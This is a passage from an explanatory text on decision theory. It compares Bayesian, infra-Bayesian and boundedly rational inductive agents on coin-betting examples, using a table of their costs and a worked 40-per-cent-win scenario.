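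| What it needs to profit from an ordinary coin that lands heads 70% of the time | A bias of 0.7 | "Bet on heads, and expect just under $1.10" | "Heads has a probability of at least 0.7" |
| Main cost | Can lose $1 per round forever if the rule is missing | May keep testing bad bets, and considers only the current round | Misses gains that no true hypothesis in its class guarantees, and may need far too much computation |

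Worst-case reasoning is not always the better choice. Suppose the opponent lets the agent win a random 40 per cent of its bets, so that each bet earns 20 cents on average. The boundedly rational inductive agent learns to bet if its class includes a hypothesis that recommends betting and promises just under 20 cents. The infra-Bayesian keeps declining to bet unless it has a hypothesis that guarantees a high enough chance of winning. The Bayesian from the start of the section, which believes in a fixed bias, bets in every round and earns an average of 20 cents, although it still expects at least 50.
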